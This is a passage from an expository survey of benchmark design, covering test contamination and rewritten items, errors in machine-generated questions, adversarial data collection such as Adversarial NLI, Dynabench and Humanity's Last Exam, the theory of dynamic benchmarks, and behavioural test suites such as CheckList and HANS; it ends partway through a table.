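They then trained each model on each of five benchmarks: ARC-Challenge, MMLU, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and RepliQA, which asks about invented people and places. For mild contamination, they mixed three copies of the test items with 20,000 ordinary training examples and trained on the mixture once. For intensive contamination, they trained on the test items alone three times. Scores rose in every case, by as much as 93 points for one model on RepliQA.

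The table gives the averages over the ten models for some of the strategies on MMLU.

| Strategy | Fidelity | Resistance (mild) | Resistance (intensive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Reordered options | 0.814 | 0.891 | 0.868 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.855 |
| MPA (six changes combined) | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
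| New question in the same style | 0.696 | 0.912 | 0.893 |
| New question requiring analysis | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

Intensive contamination changed 14.8% of the results on the unchanged test and 14.1% on the version with synonyms, so replacing words gave almost no protection. This is consistent with an earlier experiment in the opposite direction. Yang and colleagues, cited in *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026), trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test items and raised its score to the level of GPT-4. A model that can learn the answer to the original from a reworded copy can presumably also answer a reworded copy after learning the original.

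MPA reduced the share of changed results to 11.1%, but it also changed 31.4% of the clean models' results. The analysis questions reduced the share to 3.6%, with a similar loss of fidelity.

None of the 16 meaning-preserving strategies had significantly higher resistance than the unchanged test on all five benchmarks. The four meaning-changing strategies had significantly higher resistance on both benchmarks where Sun and colleagues tried them, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, but had low fidelity. Sun and colleagues conclude that no existing strategy does well on both resistance and fidelity.

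That conclusion seems right for light rewording, but it may underrate the heavier rewrites. Each significance test compares only ten models, so one unusual model can hide a real effect. On ARC-Challenge, for example, intensive contamination raised Yi-1.5-6B's score by 40 points and the other models' scores by 2 to 16.

A rewrite can also have low fidelity without changing the question. Reordering the options leaves the question and the correct answer unchanged, yet it changed 18.6% of the clean models' results on MMLU. The models were presumably guessing on many of those items, or tended to pick options in certain positions. Any other rewrite would probably have changed some of these results too, so it would be fairer to compare a strategy's fidelity with that of reordering than with a perfect 1. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) uses agreement after reordering as a memorisation check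 on newer models, including GPT-6 Luna, and low agreement there would be equally ambiguous.

A model's results on two unrelated tests can also agree fairly often by chance. If it scores 80% on each, it gets the same result on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of randomly paired items. A fidelity of about 0.67 can therefore mean that the new items are almost unrelated to the old ones. This matters less for rewrites that change a question's meaning, where the tester mainly needs the new set to cover the same subject and be about as hard overall.

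On RepliQA, translation into Chinese raised resistance to mild contamination from 0.709 to 0.966, with a fidelity of 0.962. Fidelity is automatically high here because a clean model cannot know facts about invented people, so it fails nearly every question in both languages. These scores therefore don't show that translation achieves the balance the other strategies lack. On MMLU, where clean models do know many of the answers, the same translation gave no protection.

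Resistance counts changes in both directions. On the unchanged GSM8K, mild contamination changed 25.2% of the results but raised average accuracy by only 11.5 points. About 18.4% of the results must therefore have gone from wrong to right, and 6.8% from right to wrong. Those losses are a side effect of the extra training, not a benefit of memorisation, so rewording the questions could hardly prevent them.

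Finally, some of the "clean" models may already have been contaminated. The three detection methods did not flag Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, but the gap between the Phi family's GSM8K and GSM1k scores suggests some earlier exposure. A model that has already learned some items has less to gain from further contamination, which makes the unchanged test look more resistant to contamination than it is.

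### Rewrites that break the answer key

Sun and colleagues give an example from TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. MPA rewrote the question "At what age can you vote?" by adding an introduction about democratic participation and asking for the minimum age in the United States. Voting ages differ between countries, so the original answer was no longer correct. As with the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, a model that answers the new question correctly can lose the mark, while one that repeats the memorised answer gets it.

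Adding wrong options carries a similar risk. In Sun and colleagues' example, one of the "wrong" options added to the ocean question is that the Sun generates tides directly. The Sun's gravity does cause tides, though smaller ones than the Moon's, so a well-informed solver could reasonably choose that option.

When a rewrite changes a question's meaning, the answer key depends on the model's knowledge. One MMLU item asks which of two people did something clearly wrong, one who leaves a hotel iron on or one who abandons their family. GPT-4o rewrote this as a question about how contemporary ethics defines moral wrong. It gave the violation of a universal law as the answer, while a human expert chose the option about fairness and justice. Philosophers do not agree on either definition, so discarding the item would probably have been best.

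Rewriting can also change a question's difficulty while the answer key stays correct. An ARC-Challenge item asks for the products of a reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide. The analysis version asks how the products of that reaction compare with those of other neutralisation reactions, which requires knowledge of several reactions instead of one.

### Error rates and automated checks

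These examples do not show how common such faults are. One of the few careful counts comes from *LatestEval* (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023), a related pipeline that writes questions about new texts. *LatestEval* collected scientific papers, BBC news articles and GitHub project descriptions from a single week in July 2023. The pipeline finds important information in a text, such as the definition of a term, and uses it as the answer. GPT-4 does much of this work and writes most of the questions. The pipeline then replaces the sentences containing the answer with a placeholder, so the model under test has to infer the answer from the rest of the text.

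At least three people checked each of 783 items and found three kinds of fault:

| Fault | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is not faithful to the text | 36 | 4.6% |
| The remaining text is not enough to answer the question | 46 | 5.9% |
| The answer still appears elsewhere in the text | 17 | 2.2% |

The paper's percentages are slightly lower than its counts imply. If no item had two faults, about one in eight was faulty. In one unfaithful item, the text listed city mapping and forest management as uses of a technique, and GPT-4 added autonomous vehicles, which were not in the text. Li and colleagues suggested adding a stage that reviews each item and removes doubtful ones, and pipelines from 2026 have such stages.

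The rewriting model in *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026) must also answer each question it rewrites. The pipeline discards the item if a judge model finds that the new question or answer differs too much from the original. This could catch a change like the one in the voting question. The judge also rates how much each version gives away about the answer, and the pipeline drops any rewrite that gives away more than the original. The paper calls the resulting test strictly more difficult, but this is only the judge's estimate. The rewrites were meant to remove ambiguity, which often makes a question easier, as some *RePro* results show.

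*SkillGenBench* (2026) has a model attempt each new task with and without the source document. If the model succeeds without the document, it may have learned the answer in training. If it fails with the document, the text may be missing something, though the task may also just be hard. Rejected tasks go back to a model for repair, along with the reasons for rejection.

A third approach is to write the solution before the question. For *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) generated 1,854 multiple-choice problems from textbooks on machine learning and finance. Gemini 3.1 Pro first builds a chain of steps that leads to an answer, then writes a question that requires those steps. Claude Opus 4.6 checks each step, which is easier than solving the problem from scratch, and Gemini repairs whatever fails.

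Experts then solved a random tenth of the problems and found 3 wrong answers among 100 machine-learning problems and none among 102 finance problems. Islam and colleagues compare this with published error rates of 5% for GSM8K and 6.5% for MMLU. The comparison is not conclusive for machine learning, because 3 errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

The experts also checked 88 problems that Gemini or Claude had answered incorrectly, since a wrong key would make a good model appear to fail. Only two of the 88 keys were wrong. But this check cannot reveal mistakes that both models share. If Gemini writes a wrong answer and Claude accepts it, both may well choose it again when they take the test, and the problem will count as solved.

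Generating all the problems cost $515. The experts needed about 24 minutes for each one they checked, so reviewing the whole set would take around 750 hours.

### Reworded GPQA questions in a model's training data

Rewording can also put test questions into training data. In July 2026, a German research consortium released Soofi S, an open model with about 32 billion parameters. Its training data included a collection called QA-base, which was supposed to contain reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks, in English and German. People who examined the published data found that it also contained reworded questions from the GPQA test set, including the widely used subset GPQA Diamond.

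The consortium confirmed this in a revised version of its report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026). GPQA has no separate practice questions, and the whole test is on the site Hugging Face under the default label "train", which the consortium's software used to select material. An audit found the same mistake with three other benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, but the consortium had not reported scores on those.

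Nobody noticed the problem during training. The model's score on GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% in the later stage, with no jump when the reworded questions entered the training data. The 11-point gain did not stand out because, over the same stage, the model also gained 18.3 points on the programming test HumanEval and 9.0 points on the science part of MMLU. Measuring how much of the gain came from the GPQA questions would require a second training run without them.

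The contaminated score had already served as evidence of the model's quality. The Decoder's original article, *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), reported that the consortium's choice of training data had raised the model's GPQA Diamond score 9.6 points above that of an Nvidia model with the same design. Droste and colleagues have since removed all GPQA results and recalculated the averages for every model they compared. According to The Decoder, the ranking stayed the same, and a consortium member's tests on unpublished questions confirmed the other results.

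QA-base may still have raised the remaining scores. It was meant to contain reworded practice questions from well-known benchmarks, which could improve results on the real tests in the way Spiesberger and colleagues observed with MuSR. Droste and colleagues point out that the developers of Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 used comparable material, so Soofi S is not unusual in using it.

The consortium now addresses the cause of the mistake by checking every source against a list of approved training sets. It also searches the final training data for strings that overlap with its test questions, but this search would probably have missed most of the GPQA items, since such searches rarely catch reworded copies.

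## Collecting questions that current models get wrong

Most of the methods so far try to make new items about as hard as the old ones. Adversarial data collection instead keeps only the items that a chosen model, the target model, gets wrong. This screens out questions that the model has memorised, since it would answer those correctly. The method became popular around 2020, when models were matching human scores on new language tests within a year or two.

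### The rounds of Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, applied the method to natural language inference. In this task, a model reads a short text and a statement, and decides whether the text makes the statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. A round went as follows:

1. A paid online worker received a text and a label, such as "definitely incorrect", and wrote a statement to fit the label.
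2. The target model labelled the statement, and the writer saw how probable it considered each label. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later ones.
3. If the model was wrong, two other people labelled the statement, and a third broke any tie. The researchers dropped items on which the writer and the checkers still disagreed.
4. They put some of the confirmed errors into a test set. The training set got other items, including ones the model had labelled correctly.
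5. They trained a new model on the enlarged training set, and it became the target of the next round.

One text explained that melee weapons, unlike ranged weapons, are for hand-to-hand combat. The writer submitted the statement "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model classified it as correct, although the text contradicts it.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
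| Target model | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Training items | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Confirmed error rate of the target | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average time per confirmed error | 199 s | 355 s | 284 s |

The third round added news, fiction and other kinds of text to the Wikipedia texts used in the first two. On Wikipedia texts alone, the error rate fell again, to 6.9%. The target models became harder to fool, partly because the stronger RoBERTa had replaced BERT.

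The content of the items changed too. About 38% of the first round's items involved numbers, such as working out someone's age from two dates, compared with 10% in the third. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) suggests that this is because writers try many kinds of reasoning and settle on those that the current target model gets wrong. A target trained on the first round's items should have become better with numbers. The mix of skills in such a test is therefore unplanned and depends on the weaknesses of one model.

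### Dynabench

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, turned this procedure into a public website where people could try to fool a model and see its answer at once. They considered a model's worst case more interesting than its average case, because the worst case matters most when people rely on a model in critical systems. The site started with four tasks:

| Task | Rounds | Items | Confirmed error rate |
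|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Answering questions about a text | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Telling praise from complaint | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Detecting hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

These rates are high partly because people were trying to cause errors, so they do not mean that the models failed a third of ordinary questions. The rates are also hard to compare because the tasks had different target models. The first rate is puzzling because Adversarial NLI supplied nearly all of those items, yet Nie and colleagues report an error rate of only 9.5% over their three rounds. The two teams presumably counted unsuccessful attempts to fool the model differently.

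An Adversarial NLI item cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI, two ordinary tests of the same task. Kiela and colleagues expected the cost to rise as models improved, but hoped the items would stay useful for longer.

*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) let researchers upload whole models to the platform, which then ran them. Researchers could therefore test a new model on old rounds and measure its speed and memory use. *Dynatask* (2022) added tools for setting up new tasks. MLCommons, the group behind AILuminate, later took over the platform and used it for other data competitions.

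The original tasks are now mainly of historical interest. Models answered them with a label or a short extract, so it was easy to tell when a model was wrong. Kiela and colleagues left free-form answers for later research, and these are what people mostly want from today's models. Finding a leading model's mistakes also often takes an expert now.

### Automatic filters and Humanity's Last Exam

Adversarial filtering takes less human work, because a program removes the easy items from an existing collection. In HellaSwag (2019), the task is to choose which of four endings best continues a description of an everyday scene. A language model generated the wrong endings, and HellaSwag kept those that the target model misclassified as real. People scored about 95% and the best models of the time under 50%, but GPT-4 matched the human score in 2023.

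AFLite is a general filter for tests with fixed labels. The target model first turns each item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. AFLite then trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the collection, and each predicts the labels of items it has not seen. AFLite removes the items that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats the process until a pass removes very few.

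The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Academics wrote difficult questions in their own fields, and a program tested each one on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. A short-answer question went on to human review only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could go on if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess.

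The models used for screening scored under 10% on the finished exam. Their scores were above zero partly because a model may answer the same question differently each time. In November 2025, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this figure is a lower bound on what the best ones can do in late 2026.

### Selection against the target model

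Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 items correctly, and their errors are independent. If a tester keeps only the 200 items that A got wrong, A scores 0% on them by construction. B still scores about 80%, because its errors are unrelated to A's. The two models now differ by about 80 points, even though they were equally accurate on the full set.

Now add a model C, a successor of A that corrects half of A's errors and makes no new ones:

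| Model | All 1,000 items | The 200 items that A got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A (target) | 80% | 0% |
| B (independent of A) | 80% | 80% |
| C (improved version of A) | 90% | 50% |

C is clearly better than B, but the filtered test ranks it 30 points lower.

Using several targets still puts each of them at a disadvantage. If the tester keeps only items that both A and B get wrong, 40 of the 1,000 are left. Both targets score 0% on those, while a third model that is equally accurate but makes errors independently of them still scores 80%.

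Adversarial NLI shows the same effect. After training on the first round, BERT scored 32.6% on the second round's test items and RoBERTa scored 19.3%. RoBERTa was the better model on both SNLI and MNLI, but it was also the target for the second round. Random guessing would give 33%, so RoBERTa's score mostly reflects how the researchers chose the items.

Selection also favours items with a wrong answer key. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have one, and the target is marked wrong on all of them. If it gets 90% of the other 950 right, it fails 95 of them, so 50 of the 145 selected items (34%) are faulty. A better target that gets 98% right fails only 19 sound items, and the faulty share rises to 72%. Human checkers remove many faulty items, but they have to become more accurate as models improve. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the text-only chemistry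 and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. A later review by the exam's makers found a lower rate.

### The effect of the filter on rankings

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured these effects with AFLite. For each of four tests, they used 18 models in turn as the target and scored all 18 on each filtered version. They changed AFLite so that the classifiers filtering the test items learned only from training items.

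Filtering with a stronger target model left items that were harder for nearly every model. On the full MNLI test, most models scored between 80% and 90%. On the items that remained after filtering with the strongest target, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

The ranking of the models depended on which one had served as the target. A model almost always fell several places when a model from its own family was used for filtering, and none rose, though the weakest had no room to fall. The order still changed between targets when Phang and colleagues excluded these cases. These changes need not reflect bias, because the MNLI scores all lay between about 35% and 45% after strong filtering, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places.

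The filter also picked out disputed items. MNLI and SNLI include five people's labels for each item, and the stronger the target, the less those people had agreed on the items that remained. Some of these items may be hard and others ambiguous or mislabelled, and the filter does not separate them. Combining several targets might make the ranking steadier, but every target Phang and colleagues tried tended to favour disputed items. They recommend testing a wide range of models and never using the target's own score as the measure of difficulty.

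### The case against adversarial tests

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to the whole approach, arguing that items current models fail are neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. A model can top an adversarial leaderboard by making different errors from the target model, even if it makes no fewer, as model B does in the table above. A developer could do this deliberately by avoiding the target's training data.

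They also argue that the method removes tests of skills the target model has already mastered. If the target handles negation perfectly, no item that tests only negation remains in the test set, so a new model that cannot handle "not" loses no marks for it.

Bowman and Dahl would rather repair ordinary tests. They want these tests to cover the whole task, have reliable labels, contain enough items and discourage social bias. Collecting enough items becomes more expensive as models improve. A few thousand can be enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. (The standard error formula for the difference between two scores gives only about twelve times as many if the models' errors are independent.) They estimate that 500,000 items, each labelled by ten people, would cost over $1 million.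 An adversarial test avoids much of this expense because it contains few easy items.

Kiela and colleagues acknowledge many of these risks. They propose using target models of several designs and scoring every model on all earlier rounds and on good static tests. The static tests are essential because even the first round leaves out whatever the first target model could already do.

Bowman and Dahl see a use for adversarial contests, in which people try to fool several systems and the organisers compare how hard each one is to fool. Because every system is a target, none has an unfair advantage. But people have to repeat the work for each new model.

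### Twenty rounds of collection

Another worry was that writers would keep reusing a few odd tricks, making the items less varied. Wallace, Williams and colleagues tested this over 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021). To keep the cost down, they used only ten paragraphs from old books, and workers wrote statements that did or did not follow from them.

Wallace and colleagues had three groups of workers each write 11,000 statements. One group had no model to fool, one tried to fool the same model throughout, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. The researchers then trained a model on each group's statements and tested all three models on about 1,000 items that experts had written about the same paragraphs without any target model.

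Training on ordinary statements gave the best results for the first four rounds. By the end, training on statements written against the retrained model worked best, giving an accuracy of 84.4%. That was 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary statements, which implies an accuracy of about 79% with ordinary statements. People scored 93.2%. An adversarial statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues still considered it better value.

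The group facing the retrained model wrote more varied statements than the group without a model. It used 25,600 different word pairs, against 23,300, and its statements resembled one another less. Its labels were also harder to guess from the statements alone. A model that did not see the paragraphs guessed 69.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.4% of the other group's.

Part of the benefit seems to be specific to the target model. ALBERT, a different model, made only about 16% fewer errors when Wallace and colleagues trained it on the adversarial statements than when they trained it on the ordinary ones. The models' gains on the ten paragraphs also did not carry over to other texts. None of the three training sets gave an advantage on MNLI items from unfamiliar sources or on HANS, which tests for one particular reading shortcut.

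The experiment resolves the concern about variety, at least for this small set of texts. It does not address Bowman and Dahl's main objection, because it used adversarial items for training and ordinary ones for testing, and a method that produces good training data can still produce an unfair test.

### A theory of repeated rounds

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether models must keep improving if the rounds of data collection continue. Their mathematical analysis assumes, in the method's favour, that people find every kind of item the current model gets wrong and that a perfect model exists. It also assumes that developers can always reduce the error rate on the current data to a small number ε, but not necessarily to zero. At the end, all the models vote on each answer.

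Suppose the starting data represents everything the models should be able to do. The first model gets a share ε of it wrong. The next dataset is half original data and half items that the first model failed. The second model fails at most ε of this mixture. Even if all its errors fall in the second half, it fails at most 2ε of those items, so the share of all items that both models fail is at most:

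ε × 2ε = 2ε²

The third model trains on equal parts of the original data and the two sets of errors. The same reasoning shows that it shares at most 3ε² with the first model's errors and 6ε² with the second's. The majority vote is wrong only when at least two models are wrong, so:

error of the vote ≤ 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε²

For ε = 1%, the error falls from 1% to at most 0.11% after three rounds. (The 11 comes from this simple count. The published theorem says only that the error is of the order of ε².)

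More rounds may not help. Shirali and colleagues prove that the error can remain at ε²/8 or more, however many rounds there are and however the organisers weight the data and the votes. Models can, in effect, forget how to handle the errors found in earlier rounds. After ten rounds, each set of old errors makes up only one-eleventh of the data, so a model can get 11ε of that set wrong, or 11% if ε is 1%, and still meet its target error rate of ε on the data as a whole.

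Wrong or disputed labels make this problem worse. If a share δ of the items has random labels, and δ is larger than ε, these items make up a substantial part of the collected data, because no model can do well on them and people keep reporting them as errors. Phang and colleagues saw something similar in practice when AFLite favoured items that people disagreed about.

In a layered design, the organisers run three rounds, combine the three models by majority vote, and treat the result as a single model. They collect its errors, add them to the starting data and run three more rounds, then repeat this process once. A final vote combines the three results. This takes nine rounds of model building and reduces the error to the order of ε³. Ignoring constant factors, an ε of 1% would give an error of about 1 in 10,000 with the simple design and 1 in a million with the layered one. Shirali and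 colleagues had hoped for ε⁴, but they prove that this design cannot guarantee it. They also doubt that adding more layers would be practical.

The theorem shows only that progress can stall. To see how often it does, Shirali and colleagues simulated the simple design 100 times on CIFAR-10 images and 50 times on SNLI. They kept only items that an existing model had answered correctly, so a perfect score was possible. The average error still levelled off above zero on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, runs that began badly tended to stay bad even with more rounds.

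The theory is consistent with Wallace and colleagues' finding that their models kept improving well beyond the third round. Their best model still got 15.6% of the test items wrong, and the theoretical limit concerns models that are already much more accurate. They also retrained one model on all the data instead of letting the models vote. The theory applies to the quality of the models that such a process produces and does not address whether the collected items rank other models fairly.

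### Tests that models run on each other

A language model can take over finding hard questions, which makes extra rounds much cheaper. In *MACEval*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) have one model interview another. The interviewer writes ten questions at each level of difficulty and raises the level, for example by using longer strings of text or larger programs, until the other model gets everything wrong. A third model supervises and can require new questions. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against difficulty, so each further level a model reaches adds to its score.

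Interviewers make many mistakes. Between 2% and 52% of GPT-4o's questions, depending on the task, broke the required format or repeated earlier ones. Giving the interviewer the record of a related task reduced this share by 22 percentage points on average. A weaker interviewer, Qwen2.5-7B, also gave wrong answer keys for 56% of its questions about tree diagrams, which the researchers found by computing the answers with a program. The choice of interviewer can also limit the level a model reaches. On a debugging task, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached level 17 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as interviewer, but only level 13 with Qwen2.5-7B.

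MACEval adjusts the difficulty without targeting a model's particular weaknesses. *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (Chen, Zhang and Zhai, 2026) includes a more direct contest, one of six games in a knockout tournament named after the television series *Squid Game*. Two models start with a supply of chips, and one writes questions intended to defeat the other. The answering model loses a chip for each wrong answer and gains one for each right answer. The questioner receives the result each time and can change its approach.

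The questioners mostly failed. The study entered 52 models in 20 tournaments, and nearly all those that reached this game did better at answering than at asking. Most of their questions tested factual knowledge, on which the leading models are strong. One likely reason for the failures is that a questioner must be able to answer its own question, and models with similar training tend to be able to answer similar questions. The people who wrote examples for Adversarial NLI had an advantage because they could easily judge sentences that confused the model.

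MACEval's results have an average correlation of about 0.95 with those of LiveBench and Chatbot Arena, which the researchers take as a sign that the method works. The tournament has the same lead researcher, but its results have a correlation of only 0.37 with Chatbot Arena's, which the researchers take as a sign that the tournament measures a separate ability.

Neither correlation is conclusive, because a new test can agree with an old one if both measure general ability, and disagree if its scores depend heavily on luck. Luck and the tournament's rules probably did affect the scores here. The first game, in which models must interrupt a long task to give a security code, eliminated 65% of the entrants on average, so most models never played the other five. Changing the order of the games also changed the survival rates considerably. To show that the tournament measures a stable ability,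 the researchers would need to check that the same models do well with different opponents and a different order of games.

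## Test suites that check one behaviour at a time

A behavioural test suite starts from a list of what a model should be able to do, with a set of small, mostly easy tests for each item. The skills it covers are therefore chosen in advance, whereas adversarial data collection gathers whatever one model happens to get wrong. The result is a profile of the model's weaknesses instead of a single score.

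### The CheckList grid

Software engineers have long tested programs by comparing their outputs with the expected ones, without looking at how the program works inside. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied this practice to language models and called their method CheckList. The tester draws a grid with a row for each skill and a column for each of three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers.
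- In an invariance test, the tester changes something that should not matter, and the model's answer should stay the same.
- In a directional expectation test, the tester makes a change that should push the answer in a known direction.

A small grid for a program that sorts hotel reviews into positive, neutral and negative might look like this:

| Skill | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
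|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "The room was spotless." (positive) | "The room" becomes "Our room" | Add "The staff were rude." (not more positive) |
| Negation | "The breakfast was not bad." (positive or neutral) | "isn't" becomes "is not" | "clean" becomes "not clean" (less positive) |
| Time | "I used to hate this hotel, but now I like it." (positive) | "last week" becomes "last month" | Add "It has gone downhill since." (not more positive) |

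Only the first column needs an answer key. The other two compare the model's answers before and after a change, much as fidelity does for rewritten items, so the tester can use real, unlabelled reviews. Templates generate hundreds of cases for each cell, and the measure is the failure rate, the share of those cases in which the model does not do what the tester expects.

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on three commercial services that classify text as positive or negative. The table shows some of the failure rates in percent.

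| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain praise or complaint in a short sentence | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 |
| Negated complaint ("The food is not poor.") | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 |
| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't.") | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
| Invariance: a different place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Directional: an added complaint ("You are lame.") | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 |

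These services have changed a great deal since, so the figures are only of historical interest. Even at the time, they did not measure how often customers got a wrong answer, because the researchers wrote the sentences for the first three tests themselves, altered real tweets about airlines for the last two, and reported a selection of tests with high failure rates.

Testing one behaviour at a time can reveal failures that an average score hides. A BERT model trained on film reviews correctly classified 91.5% of the test reviews that contained a negation, but failed 74% of the cases where a neutral phrase separated the negation from the praise, as in "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great".

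Much of CheckList's benefit seems to come from its list of skills to test. In a two-hour study with 18 participants, those without guidance found an average of 2.2 significant bugs in a model. Participants who also got short descriptions of the skills found 5.5, and adding the template tools raised this only to 6.2. Microsoft's team, which already had special tests for negation, found many previously unknown bugs in a five-hour session. It also thought of cases that the researchers had missed, such as the implied complaint in "I wish it was good".

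### Items on which a shortcut fails

A shortcut is a rule that usually gives the right answer but is not the skill the test is supposed to measure. Ribeiro and colleagues found one in a BERT model that answers questions about short texts. When the text said that a man was not a doctor and a woman was, the model named the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time. When the sexes were swapped, it made the corresponding mistake only 3.2% of the time. This difference suggests that the model mostly ignores "not" and relies on a stereotype. The average error rate, about 46%, would hide the difference and suggest instead that the model is confused by "not".

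McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a whole dataset, HANS, on this kind of split. Like Adversarial NLI, it asks whether a statement follows from a text, and it targets three shortcuts. Each one is a special case of the one before:

| Shortcut: a statement follows if it is... | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| made of words from the text | "The pilot was thanked by the nurse." So the nurse thanked the pilot. | "The nurse thanked the pilot." So the pilot thanked the nurse. |
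| an unbroken run of words from the text | "Tired pilots thanked the nurse." So pilots thanked the nurse. | "The nurse near the pilot laughed." So the pilot laughed. |
| a complete clause or phrase of the text | "Before the pilot slept, the nurse left." So the pilot slept. | "If the pilot slept, the nurse left." So the pilot slept. |

HANS has 30,000 items, and the shortcut gives the right answer on half of them. A model that always follows the shortcut scores 100% on that half and 0% on the other, while a model with the intended skill does well on both. The overall score would be misleading, since following the shortcut gives 50%, the same as guessing.

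McCoy and colleagues tested four models they had trained on MNLI. All four were nearly perfect on items where the shortcuts work and mostly scored under 10% on items where they fail. BERT, which scored 84% on MNLI, answered none of the items with subject and object swapped correctly. The models had little reason to learn anything better, because MNLI's training set has 2,158 examples that fit the first shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the text contains a negation that the statement lacks, which a model can handle with another shortcut.

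HANS is also harder than MNLI for people. Online workers scored 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. But they did about equally well on the two halves of HANS (75% and 77%), so difficulty does not explain why the models did so much worse on one half.

Adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data largely solved the problem, at least on HANS. To see what BERT had learned, McCoy and colleagues withheld some sentence types from the added examples. BERT then scored 0% on passive examples where the statement follows from the sentence, probably because the statement did not follow in any of the passive examples left in the added data. BERT had apparently learned a new shortcut in place of the old one. A good HANS score is therefore weak evidence of the intended skill if the model has trained on examples built from the HANS templates.

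Unlike HANS, contrast sets don't require the tester to guess the shortcut in advance. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to existing test items that usually change the right answer. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase modifies "talks". If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, the phrase modifies "demanded". A model that always links "with" to "talks" gets the first sentence right and the second wrong. An edit that changes the answer but leaves a superficial clue in place will catch any model that relies on that clue, even if nobody knows what the clue is.

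The experts made the edits without checking them against a model, to avoid the bias towards one model's weaknesses that affects adversarial tests. Gardner and colleagues edited ten datasets and also measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and all its edited versions right. Some of the results, in percent:

| Dataset and task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
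|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, praise or complaint in film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a text | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP, questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English, which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Consistency is always lower than accuracy, so it needs a baseline for comparison. If a model's errors on the original and edited items were unrelated, its consistency with one edit per item would be the product of its accuracies on the two sets. For the film reviews, that is 0.938 × 0.842, or 79%, close to the actual 77.8%. For the phrases, it is about 30%, far above the actual 17.3%. The program for that task tended to make the same choice for both versions, so it often got exactly one of them right, as a model relying on a shortcut would.

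The researchers also took four of the tests themselves, without seeing the edits beforehand. Their score fell by 0.4 points on the edited film reviews, compared with 9.6 for the model. On Quoref, which tests whether a reader can tell who a text refers to, their score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so the edits may have made those questions harder. These figures are rough because the researchers answered only about 100 items per dataset.

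### Competition problems in scrambled text

Today's models can handle most of the sentences above, so newer suites apply the same ideas to harder tasks. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, ran a large invariance test on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They presented each problem in 13 altered forms that leave the mathematics untouched and, where necessary, explained in the prompt how to undo the change. Here are four of the changes, applied to the question "How many primes are below 10?":

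| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Double negation | How many primes are below not not 10? |
| Letters of each word reversed | woH ynam semirp era woleb ?01 |
| Words alternating with those of another problem | How What many is primes the are square below of 10? 12? |
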